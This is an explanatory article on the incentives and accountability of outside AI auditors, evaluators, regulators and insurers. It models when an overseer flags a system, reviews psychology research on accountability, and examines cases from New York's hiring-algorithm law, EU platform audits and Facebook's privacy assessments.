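# Accountability and incentives of outside auditors, regulators and reviewers of AI systems

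## Who checks AI systems and what they stand to lose

Outside overseers of artificial intelligence judge an AI company's systems, or its claims about them, without belonging to the company. They include accounting firms, nonprofit evaluators, government institutes, certifiers, insurers and regulators. Most of this work began voluntarily, with developers inviting evaluators in, and lawmakers have started to build on it. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law that requires major developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) to undergo an independent audit every year. In September California's governor signed two laws on auditing AI, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Auditors are scarce. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complained that the Illinois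 statute describes a profession that does not exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the specialised workforce is probably a few hundred people.

Every review of an AI system involves three parties. The developer builds the system and usually wants to release it. The overseer is any outside person or body that judges the system or its developer. The third party is the people who suffer if the overseer is wrong, such as a patient who receives false medical advice or a firm whose network an attacker enters with a model's help. These people seldom choose or pay the overseer, and they see little of the information it sees. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders bear the risks of frontier systems but have little ability to scrutinise or contest them. An overseer typically works on behalf of people it will never meet, while relying on the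 developer for information and often for money.

A developer that misjudges its own product can lose customers or face lawsuits. An overseer's losses from misjudging that product are much less obvious. The overseer's stake is anything it gains or loses because of its verdict, or because that verdict proves right or wrong.

### The kinds of overseer

The most familiar kind of outside checker is an audit firm that the developer hires and pays. Large accounting firms now sell "AI audits", and PwC is reportedly the furthest along (Langenbucher 2026, *AI Gatekeepers*). Legal scholars call such a firm a gatekeeper, a private party that can block misconduct by refusing its approval or cooperation. For example, an auditor can refuse to sign accounts that a company needs signed.

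Nonprofit evaluators do similar technical work without selling it. The best known is METR, which measures what frontier models can do and how risky they are. Donors fund METR, and AI companies give it access to models and supply tokens, the units in which developers meter a model's use. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It has been wary of the word "auditor". According to the note *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR never intended to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight. An evaluation measures a system's properties, whereas an audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, is a systematic examination that assures others that a claim is accurate or that a company meets a standard. An organisation that promised no such assurance is less accountable if the system later fails.

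Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access like that of its staff. METR has had a team at Anthropic on these terms since October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a commercial firm, to do the same job, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. In the announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

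Governments also run testing institutes. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and tests models before and after release, but it cannot stop a release. Regulators do have legal powers. For example, the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can fine developers that break them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants American regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a model's release. *SB 813* (2026), by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes at length from the essay in which he says this.

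Two kinds of reviewer fall between private firms and public authorities. A notified body is an organisation designated under EU law to certify that products meet legal requirements. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, does this for medical devices, and the AI Act extends the arrangement to some high-risk AI. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to check AI developers against specified safety outcomes. Under California's more modest version, the state will designate auditors for their expertise in assessing risk, but developers don't have to hire one. The state has designated none yet, and the responsible agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

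Insurers end up overseeing AI systems in the course of pricing policies, because they have to estimate how likely a system is to cause a loss. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up, both audits AI products and insures them. Other insurers exclude AI-related harm from their policies, which also reflects a judgment about the risk.

### Two ways to be wrong

An overseer makes a false clearance when it passes an unsafe system or an untrue claim, and raises a false alarm when it fails or flags a safe system or a true claim. For example, an evaluator makes a false clearance by reporting that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen when it can. Reporting that the model can help when it cannot is a false alarm, which might lead the developer to hold back a harmless product for six months.

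Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Almost no outcome short of disaster would disprove a statement that risk is "low". A single review can also contain several verdicts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Either verdict could be wrong even if the other is right, and both are hard to check afterwards.

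### Corrective and formal feedback

Corrective feedback is a review that finds real faults and leads to a change in the system, the claim or the decision. Formal feedback is a review that completes the required steps and changes nothing, regardless of the facts. A clean report on a sound system also changes nothing, but this is a problem only if the reviewer would have written the same report about an unsound system.

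Outsiders cannot observe whether a reviewer would have reported a problem, so they have to rely on indirect signs. The simplest is that the reviewer sometimes reports adverse findings, such as METR's doubt about the early-warning threshold. If a reviewer has examined thirty systems and objected to none, either all thirty were sound or the reviewer is not looking for problems. But the public record can mislead, because developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of reviews that use confidential information. Brundage and colleagues warn that readers often cannot tell whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding.

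Another sign is that the developer revises its claims, for example by withdrawing a statement that a safeguard works or admitting a wider margin of error. Outsiders need the earlier draft or the reviewer's account of it to see these revisions.

Delayed or altered releases are stronger evidence that a review had an effect, since the developer has to give something up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says one mark of an effective assessment is that its recommendations can inform a developer's decisions. British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch, though the developers might have fixed them anyway. This kind of evidence can also understate a review's effect, because a company that expects a hard review may fix its system beforehand and leave the reviewers little to find.

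All of these signs show that an overseer is active, but not that it is right. An overseer could object constantly, delay every launch and be wrong each time. A sign of accuracy is a later check that agrees with the overseer's verdict. The strongest version is a back-check, a second, independent test of something an auditor has already reported on. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar check, in which outsiders re-run a developer's own tests, usually those with surprising results or results near a danger threshold. The outsiders often find errors in how the developer ran the original test, or scores that shift when someone rewords a prompt slightly.

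But outsiders need the evidence to repeat a test, and many companies have a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's published report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outside readers cannot redo the analysis behind those conclusions.

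### What each overseer stands to lose

| Overseer | Who selects it | Who pays it | What it loses after a false clearance | What it loses after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired audit firm | The developer | The developer | Reputation with other clients; damages, if a court finds it liable | The client and its future fees |
| Nonprofit evaluator | The developer, by granting access | Mainly donors; developers supply access and tokens | Credibility with donors, governments and the public | Goodwill, and perhaps access to the next model |
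| Embedded evaluator | The developer | Donors in METR's case; no settled system in general | Credibility, all the more for having seen so much | Its place inside the company |
| Government testing institute | The government, though developers mostly agree to testing voluntarily | Taxpayers | Scientific standing and political support | Developers' cooperation |
| Regulator | The legislature | Taxpayers, sometimes industry levies | Political support; officials may lose their posts | Time and authority in disputes with industry; court cases |
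| Notified body | The manufacturer, from a list of designated bodies | The manufacturer | Possibly its designation; damages, if a court finds it liable | The client's later business |
| Licensed IVO (California) | The state designates it; a developer may then hire it | The developer may pay market rates, but not by result | Its designation, if the error exposes misconduct or incompetence | The client |
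| Insurer | The developer, by buying a policy | The developer, through premiums | The claims it has to pay | The premium |

In most of these rows, the developer appoints the overseer or at least gives it access. If such an overseer raises a false alarm, it has an unhappy client the day it delivers the report. If it gives a false clearance, it suffers only after an accident happens and someone traces it back to the review. A regulator's incentives are closer to the reverse, because a disaster brings hearings and headlines, while a useful product that arrives a year late brings mostly complaints from its maker. Only the insurer has a contract that sets its loss from a false clearance as a sum of money, and that loss is capped at the policy's limit.

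Some of these legal risks are weaker than they look. California's grounds for suspending an IVO include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and doubts about competence, but not an honest and careful verdict that turns out wrong. A small nonprofit may also be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award, so larger awards add no deterrence. METR had between 21 and 50 staff when Brundage and colleagues counted, and the damages from a catastrophe would far exceed anything it could pay.

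### The dispute over whether a judge should have a stake

One side holds that an overseer has little reason to investigate thoroughly if it ends up in the same position whether its verdict is right or wrong, since its only reward for the effort is a clear conscience. Thorough investigation is expensive and risks a quarrel with the company under review. METR's inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

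Research on what AI auditors stand to lose can draw on decades of thought about financial auditors. Langenbucher sets out the standard account, in which a gatekeeper such as an auditor has less to gain from misconduct than its client and more to lose, because a reputation built over many clients is worth more than one client's fee. The theory has well-known weaknesses. Investors often cannot tell that a gatekeeper failed, one client's fees can grow until they outweigh the reputation, and a partner in the firm may benefit from being known as accommodating. Some scholars would therefore add liability for negligence, and others strict liability, under which the gatekeeper pays even if it took reasonable care. Langenbucher thinks strict liability is poorly suited to AI. Another option is to have insurers pay the auditors, since an insurer makes money by estimating risk accurately. Brundage and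 colleagues find that idea promising but recommend no payment model yet, because evidence on the alternatives is scarce. They also want safe harbours, legal rules that would protect auditors from liability if they act in good faith and follow best practice.

The other side holds that judges are impartial when they have nothing at stake. Courts remove judges who own shares in a litigant, and people still trust the remaining judges to be diligent. Anthropic applies the same idea to its evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company they assess. Its June 2026 policy framework defines independence as having no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest. California's ban on paying IVOs by result follows the same logic. On this view, diligence comes from expertise, professional pride and the duty to publish reasons, and people who are penalized for errors mostly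 learn to protect themselves.

Both sides would forbid an overseer to profit from a particular verdict, but they disagree about whether it should profit from being right. The case for impartiality is most persuasive here, because people notice when a cleared system hurts someone, but when an overseer blocks a sound system, there is rarely a chance to find out that it was sound. A penalty for errors therefore falls almost entirely on false clearances, so it encourages overseers to reject systems rather than judge them accurately.

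Those who favour consequences for overseers answer that few overseers are disinterested. Evaluators need access to the next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this need may discourage findings that would annoy the developer. Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR fails as a check partly because of personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. If pressures like these remain after the formal stakes are removed, nearly all of them favour the developer, and a penalty for false clearances would at least give overseers a reason to resist them. Those who favour an impartial judge would rather remove the pressure, through funding from other sources and access that the developer cannot withdraw, than add an opposing one.

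## How consequences change an overseer's judgement

A stake could make an overseer more accurate, or only quicker to object. Research on financial auditors offers a way to tell the two effects apart. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined the quality of an audit as the probability that the auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. The probability equals the chance of finding a fault multiplied by the chance of reporting it once found. An evaluator that finds 80% of the dangerous flaws in AI models and reports half of those therefore reports 40% of all the flaws, the same share as one that finds half and reports 80% of those.

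Skilled staff, good access and computing power all raise the chance that an overseer finds a fault. Whether it reports the fault depends on what the overseer expects to happen if it does. If it expects to lose the client, better tests won't help much. DeAngelo's definition leaves out sound systems, so an auditor that objected to every system would look perfect by that definition. Any account of an overseer's incentives therefore also has to include the harm from false alarms.

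### When an overseer speaks up

Suppose an overseer has examined a system and believes the probability that it is unsafe is p. The overseer can either flag the system or clear it.

Flagging annoys the developer whether or not the warning is right. Let V be the value of the overseer's future business with that developer (for a nonprofit, this might be the value of access to the next model), and let r be the chance that a flag destroys it. The expected loss from annoying the developer is then rV. A false alarm also brings a loss F, from public embarrassment or a legal claim by the developer, for example. The overseer thinks a false alarm has probability 1 − p, so its total expected loss from flagging is rV + (1 − p)F.

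Clearing a safe system costs nothing. If the system is unsafe, there is a chance q that someone exposes the error and traces it to the overseer, who then loses L. The expected cost of clearing is pqL. The overseer flags when clearing would cost it more:

pqL > rV + (1 − p)F

Collecting the terms that contain p gives the condition

p > (rV + F) / (qL + F)

The right-hand side is the overseer's threshold, meaning how sure it must be that a system is unsafe before it speaks up. In an invented but plausible example, an audit firm expects $5 million of future business from a developer and sees a 40% chance of losing it after a bad report. The firm faces no penalty for false alarms. If it clears an unsafe system, there is a 2% chance that the error will cost it $20 million. Then rV is $2 million and qL is $0.4 million, which puts the threshold at 500%. Nobody can be more than 100% sure, so the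 firm clears the system even when it is certain that the system is dangerous, without having been bribed.

| Situation | rV | Expected loss from clearing an unsafe system | F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2m | $0.4m | 0 | 500%: never flags |
| 30% chance of a re-test that costs a licence worth $8m | $2m | $2.8m | 0 | 71% |
| Chance of losing the business falls to 0.8% | $0.04m | $0.4m | 0 | 10% |
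| No business at risk | 0 | $0.4m | 0 | 0%: flags everything |
| No business at risk, small penalty for false alarms | 0 | $0.4m | $0.1m | 20% |

The re-test adds $2.4 million to the expected loss from a false clearance, and the firm begins to report faults it is fairly sure of. It still keeps quiet about a system it thinks is 60% likely to be unsafe. Reducing the firm's dependence on the client lowers the threshold for reporting much further, to 10%, with no increase in penalties. But this requires a fiftyfold fall in r, which a developer that can still choose its own auditor is unlikely to allow.

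An overseer with no business to lose and no penalty for false alarms makes the opposite mistake. It flags every system it has the slightest doubt about, because clearing a system carries a small risk and flagging one carries none. A penalty of only $100,000 for a false alarm raises the threshold for flagging to 20%. The $100,000 has to be the expected penalty, so if people discover one false alarm in ten, the overseer must lose $1 million for each one they discover.

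The right threshold depends on how much each kind of error harms everyone else. Let H be the harm from releasing an unsafe system and C the harm from holding back a sound one. Flagging does more good than harm when pH exceeds (1 − p)C, so the ideal threshold is C / (C + H). If an unsafe release does nine times as much damage as a needless delay, the ideal threshold is 10%. An overseer with no business at stake has a threshold of F / (F + qL), which matches the ideal if F and qL are in the same ratio as C and H. Commercial dependence breaks this match because rV raises the threshold.

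Moving the threshold doesn't make an overseer better at telling safe systems from unsafe ones. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers imagine three intelligence analysts who are equally good at spotting countries with secret nuclear programmes. One will tolerate many false alarms to avoid a single miss, another will tolerate many misses to avoid a false alarm, and the third weighs the errors equally. They make different mistakes from the same evidence. Tetlock and Mellers conclude that accountability can only change the mix of errors unless it changes how analysts process information or what information they process. Similarly, the audit firm catches more unsafe systems when its threshold falls from 71% to 10%, but it also stops more sound ones. To make fewer errors of both kinds, it has to learn more about each system, which costs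 money.

### Paying for a closer look

Suppose 10% of systems are faulty, and a $300,000 test would raise the chance of detecting a fault by 50 percentage points. The test would then catch one extra fault in every 20 reviews on average. In the starting case, each fault caught spares the auditor an expected penalty of $400,000, so the test would save the auditor an average of $20,000 per review. An auditor that watches its costs would therefore not run the test.

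The $20,000 figure is generous because it assumes that the auditor can report the fault without losing the client. At the original 40% risk of losing $5 million, the auditor would not report the fault, so the test would be worth nothing to it. With the licence at stake, finding a fault reduces the auditor's expected loss from $2.8 million to $2 million. That makes the test worth $40,000 per review, still far below its price. The test would be worth $2.5 million per review to outsiders if each faulty system did them $50 million of harm and flagging the fault prevented it.

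Larger penalties can close the gap if they increase for both false clearances and false alarms. Suppose the overseer with no business at risk and a threshold of 20% faces an expected penalty of $6 million instead of $0.4 million for a false clearance, and $1.5 million instead of $0.1 million for a false alarm. Its threshold stays at 20%, but the test now saves it $300,000 per review, just enough to cover the test's cost (assuming that the test never flags a sound system by mistake). For this overseer, the ratio of the penalties determines how readily it objects, and their size determines how thoroughly it investigates. If false alarms carried no penalty, it would have no reason to investigate, because it could avoid all penalties by flagging every system.

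It is hard to reach an expected penalty of $6 million just by making the penalty larger. If only 2% of errors are traced back to the overseer, each of those would have to cost it $300 million, which would bankrupt most of the organisations that now evaluate AI. If the chance of exposure rises to 30%, the original $20 million is enough. Under this model, it is therefore better to check overseers often than to threaten them with rare, enormous losses.

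The model also treats a 2% chance of losing $20 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $400,000, but few people or firms do. Tetlock and Mellers describe the standard economic treatment, agency theory, in which a worker's output is effort plus random noise, and pay is a fixed salary plus a bonus for output. The more noise there is, the more the worker prefers the salary alone. Results in AI oversight are very noisy, since a careful reviewer can miss a fault and a careless one can get lucky for years. If penalties are severe and partly random, some overseers will demand much higher fees or turn down difficult systems. Others may leave the field, which would be a serious loss if Brundage and colleagues are right that it has only a few hundred specialists.

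### Penalties for false alarms inside audit firms

F can matter in practice even though outsiders seldom learn that a blocked system was sound, because supervisors in audit firms impose a version of it on their own staff. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) asked 89 senior auditors from two large international firms to rate an imaginary junior colleague called Sam. Sam noticed that revenue at a client's sporting-goods division rose by about 7% while its workforce and production space shrank by about a fifth. Sam made inquiries, collected more evidence and ran over budget. Some of the seniors read that this work had uncovered revenue booked too early, while the others read that the division had moved some operations overseas and the accounts were correct.

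Sam did the same thing in both versions, in response to the same evidence. On a scale from −5 to +5, the seniors rated Sam 3.26 on average when Sam found a misstatement and 1.65 otherwise. Both scores are above the midpoint, "met expectations", so Sam got less credit for finding nothing but not a bad rating. Still, a junior auditor who wants to be promoted has some reason not to investigate the next anomaly.

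An earlier experiment with 96 seniors had produced nearly the same averages, and neither consulting the supervisor nor strong support from the client's audit committee had done much to close the gap. Brazel and colleagues then tried adding a note to the budget file explaining why the extra testing was necessary. When the work had found nothing, seniors who saw the note were more inclined to regard the overrun as a normal cost than as lost time, but they rated Sam no more fairly. The decision model treats an overseer as a single decision-maker weighing its own gains and losses, but in a real firm, the person who first sees the red flag may face a penalty for false alarms even when the firm faces none.

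Rewarding staff for justified suspicion, whatever it turns up, can backfire, even though it ought to cancel the penalty. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested such rewards in three experiments. Auditors rewarded for an appropriate but fruitless investigation saw the reward as a better result than they had expected, and afterwards avoided risking that gain. They became less sensitive to red flags in later work and less willing to tell their managers about severe ones. Scepticism increased when a supervisor rewarded such investigations consistently. The model can't explain this difference, because in it any reward for a fruitless investigation reduces F and makes the overseer readier to speak. The auditors seem to have judged the reward against their expectations, so an evaluator that praises one brave report and ignores the next may be worse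 off than if it had praised neither.

Overseers can also be penalised for warnings that were correct. Tetlock and Mellers call one version of this a self-negating prophecy, a forecast that would have come true if nobody had acted on it. If an evaluator warns that a model's safeguards are weak, and the developer strengthens them before release, nothing goes wrong and the warning looks like a false alarm. To penalise false alarms fairly, someone has to keep a copy of the system as it was on the day of the verdict and test it.

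Penalties can also make an overseer's judgement worse if whoever imposes them is poorly informed. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) describes situations in which an imperfectly informed principal (whoever the agent is supposed to serve) will rationally reward bad actions over good ones. Making the agent more accountable to that principal then makes its conduct worse. For example, a public that hears about every accident but never about a needless delay would tend to reward a regulator for objecting too much, and a larger L would aggravate the problem.

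### Answering to an audience

So far the overseer's belief p has been fixed, and consequences have affected only how the overseer acts on it. Psychology experiments suggest that consequences also change the belief.

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify one's views or actions to others, whether or not money is involved. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and concluded that whether accountability improves judgement depends on the kind. It can make people more self-critical, but it can also make them conform to their audience or defend what they have already said. It helps most when people learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion, and when they don't know what the audience thinks. According to City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, which describes Tetlock's conditions, they should also believe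 that the audience is well informed and interested in accuracy. Few real arrangements meet all these conditions. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

Much of this rests on an experiment in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989). The researchers asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to defend their opinions in a taped conversation with another participant, whom the researchers described as a liberal, as a conservative, or not at all. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and others marked the scale first. Coders scored the written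 thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how many sides of an issue the writer recognised and how well the writer connected them.

Among people who wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, those who knew nothing about their partner produced the most complex thoughts, with an average complexity score of 2.05 against 1.56 for the anonymous group. Those who knew their partner's politics scored 1.66 or 1.76 and shifted their opinions towards their partner's. On the 7-point scale of liberalism, the anonymous group averaged 4.8, people expecting a liberal partner 5.5 and people expecting a conservative one 4.4. Committing to a position first reversed the benefit of not knowing the partner's views. People who marked the scale first and knew nothing about their partner spent their effort on reasons why they were right, and scored only 1.39, compared with 1.64 for anonymous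 participants who also marked it first.

The shift in opinion shrank substantially when the researchers adjusted for the thoughts that participants had listed, which suggests that many had partly talked themselves into their partner's view rather than just saying what the partner wanted to hear. An overseer hired by a developer is in a similar position, because it knows which verdict the developer would like. In the decision model, that pressure works only through rV and only discourages reporting. If the experiment is a good guide, the pressure also lowers p, so the overseer sincerely becomes less worried and both of DeAngelo's probabilities fall. Penalties for concealing a fault would do little about this, because the overseer doesn't think it is concealing anything. The result for people who had committed themselves points to a further problem for evaluators who review one model after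 another from the same company, because each clearance gives them something to defend in the next review.

The experiment has clear limits as evidence about auditors. It measured how complex people's thoughts were, not whether they were correct, because the issues had no correct answer. Even the best group scored only 2.05 out of 7 for complexity. Participants also risked nothing worse than an uncomfortable conversation.

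Later studies have used working professionals. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, in which accountability sometimes led people to stress the information their own constituency would accept rather than the most accurate information. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* reports more encouraging results. It gave professional regulators and students a case with conflicting and incomplete information, and told some of them that they would have to account for their judgement. The accountable regulators took longer, remembered the facts better and did not give undue weight to what they had read last. The study relied on these signs of careful work because in ambiguous cases it may be impossible to know, even afterwards, what the right judgement was. It also reports that 83% of the psychological research on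 accountability took place in laboratories and 73% used mostly students, so results from actual regulators deserve extra weight.

### Answering for the method or for the result

An overseer can be held accountable for its process (how it reached a verdict) or its outcome (whether the verdict was right). The decision model covers only outcomes, because L and F both depend on the overseer being wrong. Real rules for overseers often concern process, and California's grounds for suspending a licensed verifier are one example.

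Laboratory research mostly favours holding people accountable for their process rather than for the outcome. In 1996 the psychologists Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had people judge the attitudes of others and state how confident they were. Participants who were accountable for their process gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that the things they called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared accountability for the outcome to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, because it motivated people without showing them how to do better. Other psychologists suspect that it also causes enough stress to make thinking rigid, while people who answer for their process feel safe as long as they can defend what they did.

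*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) gives two reasons to distrust this pattern. First, in most of the experiments, people who had to defend their process did not know what the researchers considered a good process. They in effect faced an audience with unknown views, the arrangement that Tetlock's earlier experiment had found most favourable. Real organisations write their procedures down, and staff can satisfy a written procedure without much thought. Second, the experiments may have treated the groups unequally. People accountable for process usually expected an interview about their reasoning, which implies that somebody values it, while those accountable for outcomes often just received a bonus for accuracy. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may have come from being treated with respect.

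The benefit of process accountability also varies with the task. In three studies reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga had people make judgements from several cues. Process accountability produced better judgements when each cue could be weighed separately, but not when the meaning of one cue depended on the others. Judging whether an AI system is safe looks more like the second kind of task, since a dangerous ability may matter a great deal with weak safeguards and very little with strong ones. Another experiment, reported in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found no benefit.

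The largest test of outcome accountability took place outside the laboratory, in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied its 1,850 volunteers in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. The researchers gave all the volunteers a 90-minute forecasting course, then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful each written explanation was and how well it applied the course's guidelines.

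The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs scores 0.125. The averaged forecasts of the outcome group scored 0.28, those of the mixed group 0.30 and those of the process group 0.33. The outcome group's lead over the process group was larger on questions later in the season, which is consistent with its members learning from their mistakes. Among individual forecasters, the overall difference was small and depended on how the researchers measured error.

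A separate group that wasn't accountable to anyone did much worse, at 0.41, but it is a poor comparison because its members were recruited through media coverage, met fewer entry requirements and did not take the course. Skipping the course probably didn't matter, since other untrained forecasters who were accountable for their accuracy did as well as trained ones, but the difference in recruitment might have affected the result.

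Process accountability had the advantage of producing more persuasive explanations. Explanations from the process group led readers to revise their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the mixed group and 8.2% for the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of those revisions were improvements. The mixed group came close to the best result on both accuracy and persuasion, so combining the two kinds of accountability is attractive for overseers who must be right and also convince a government or a board.

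The tournament suited outcome accountability unusually well because every question had a definite answer and forecasters learned the result of one about three times a month. Cotra complains that AI companies rarely make claims that anyone could check in this way. Overseers could make some of their judgements checkable, for instance by giving a probability that somebody will break a particular safeguard within six months. The Brier score also improves on a simple pass or fail because it penalises errors in both directions, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe, without applying a threshold. That holds only if the score is the main thing at stake, since an evaluator that could lose a $5 million client would still have a reason to shade its estimate.

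Process and outcome accountability both work less well once people learn to game them. Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can become an empty ritual for deflecting critics. People judged on outcomes can manipulate their scores. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose every year, shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to keep profits rising. Tetlock and Mellers expect that analysts under similar pressure would fill their records with easy predictions. An AI evaluator could similarly improve its record by mainly reviewing harmless products.

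Financial auditing has records of both how well auditors do their work and how often their opinions are right, and the two conflict. American inspectors recently found deficiencies at a rate of 46%, which the head of the country's audit regulator called "unacceptably high". Yet *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) finds that auditors' opinions are extraordinarily accurate, and that the market value lost when companies disclose serious misstatements is about 0.025% of the market's average value in a year. The inspectors may be punishing lapses that don't change the auditor's opinion. But high accuracy is weak evidence of diligence, because undiscovered misstatements don't count against an auditor and most companies' accounts are sound before they are audited. Similarly, if one AI system in ten is faulty, an evaluator that clears all of them without running any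 tests will be right 90% of the time.

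## What outside reviews of AI have found and changed

Outside reviewers have quite often changed what companies write about their AI systems, but there are few public cases of them changing what companies do with those systems. The public record is limited, and most of it comes from New York City's law on hiring algorithms, the European Union's audits of large online platforms, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on its own models. An older case, Facebook's privacy assessments in the 2010s, is known to have ended badly.

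### Hiring algorithms in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job applicants. Employers that use such software must post an independent bias audit every year and notify candidates, or face civil penalties (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The employer or the software's vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

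The auditor's main job is to calculate an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group, which is the share of the group's applicants that the tool selects divided by the share for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

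Such an audit can correct a tool only through publicity, and few employers have published one. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. Only 18 had posted audit reports, and 13 had posted notices to candidates. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most of the tools are fair, but employers can also avoid publishing bad results. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an employer that dislikes its result can conclude that it never needed an audit. It can also drop the tool, which would be a real correction. Outsiders cannot distinguish either response from never having used an algorithm, so Wright and colleagues could not say how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law.

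In December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the responsible city department had enforced the law. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and the department's compliance reviews inaccurate. The department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed no AI use and posted no audit.

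The Comptroller checked a regulator's work, and his review has produced the most visible corrective feedback in the New York system. He made 13 recommendations, and the department committed to adopting most of them. But the 17 cases were potential breaches of the law's requirements and do not show whether any hiring tool treated applicants unfairly.

### Platform audits in Europe and at Facebook

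European law requires more of both auditor and company than New York's does. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor judges whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess the risks from its recommendation algorithms. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend changes. The platform then has a month to adopt a report explaining what it will do or why it refuses. Outsiders can compare the auditor's objections with the platform's response, which they cannot do in New York.

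Auditors have been willing to object, and gave negative opinions in several of the first reports, which the platforms published in late 2024. A negative opinion sounds harsher than it is, because the European Commission's detailed rules require one whenever a platform fails even a single obligation, so a platform with a gap in its record-keeping could get the same overall opinion as one that ignored serious risks to children.

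It is harder to tell whether the auditors caught the breaches that mattered. Comparing their conclusions with the Commission's later findings may not settle this, because the auditors might have been following positions the Commission had already taken. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid "verified" checkmarks, its advertising archive and the access it gave researchers to data, but it had sent X its preliminary findings on all three points in July 2024, before any audit report was public. A better test would use obligations on which an auditor passed a platform before the Commission had taken any position. The first round of audits offered few of these, since the Commission had already opened cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta.

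The Facebook assessments are easier to judge because more time has passed. In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about privacy. The resulting order required an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years, and Facebook hired PwC. For February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. In December 2015, during that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data that a quiz app had harvested from its users. Facebook later estimated that the harvest might have affected up to 87 million people. Newspapers revealed its scale to the public in 2018, and in 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the order.

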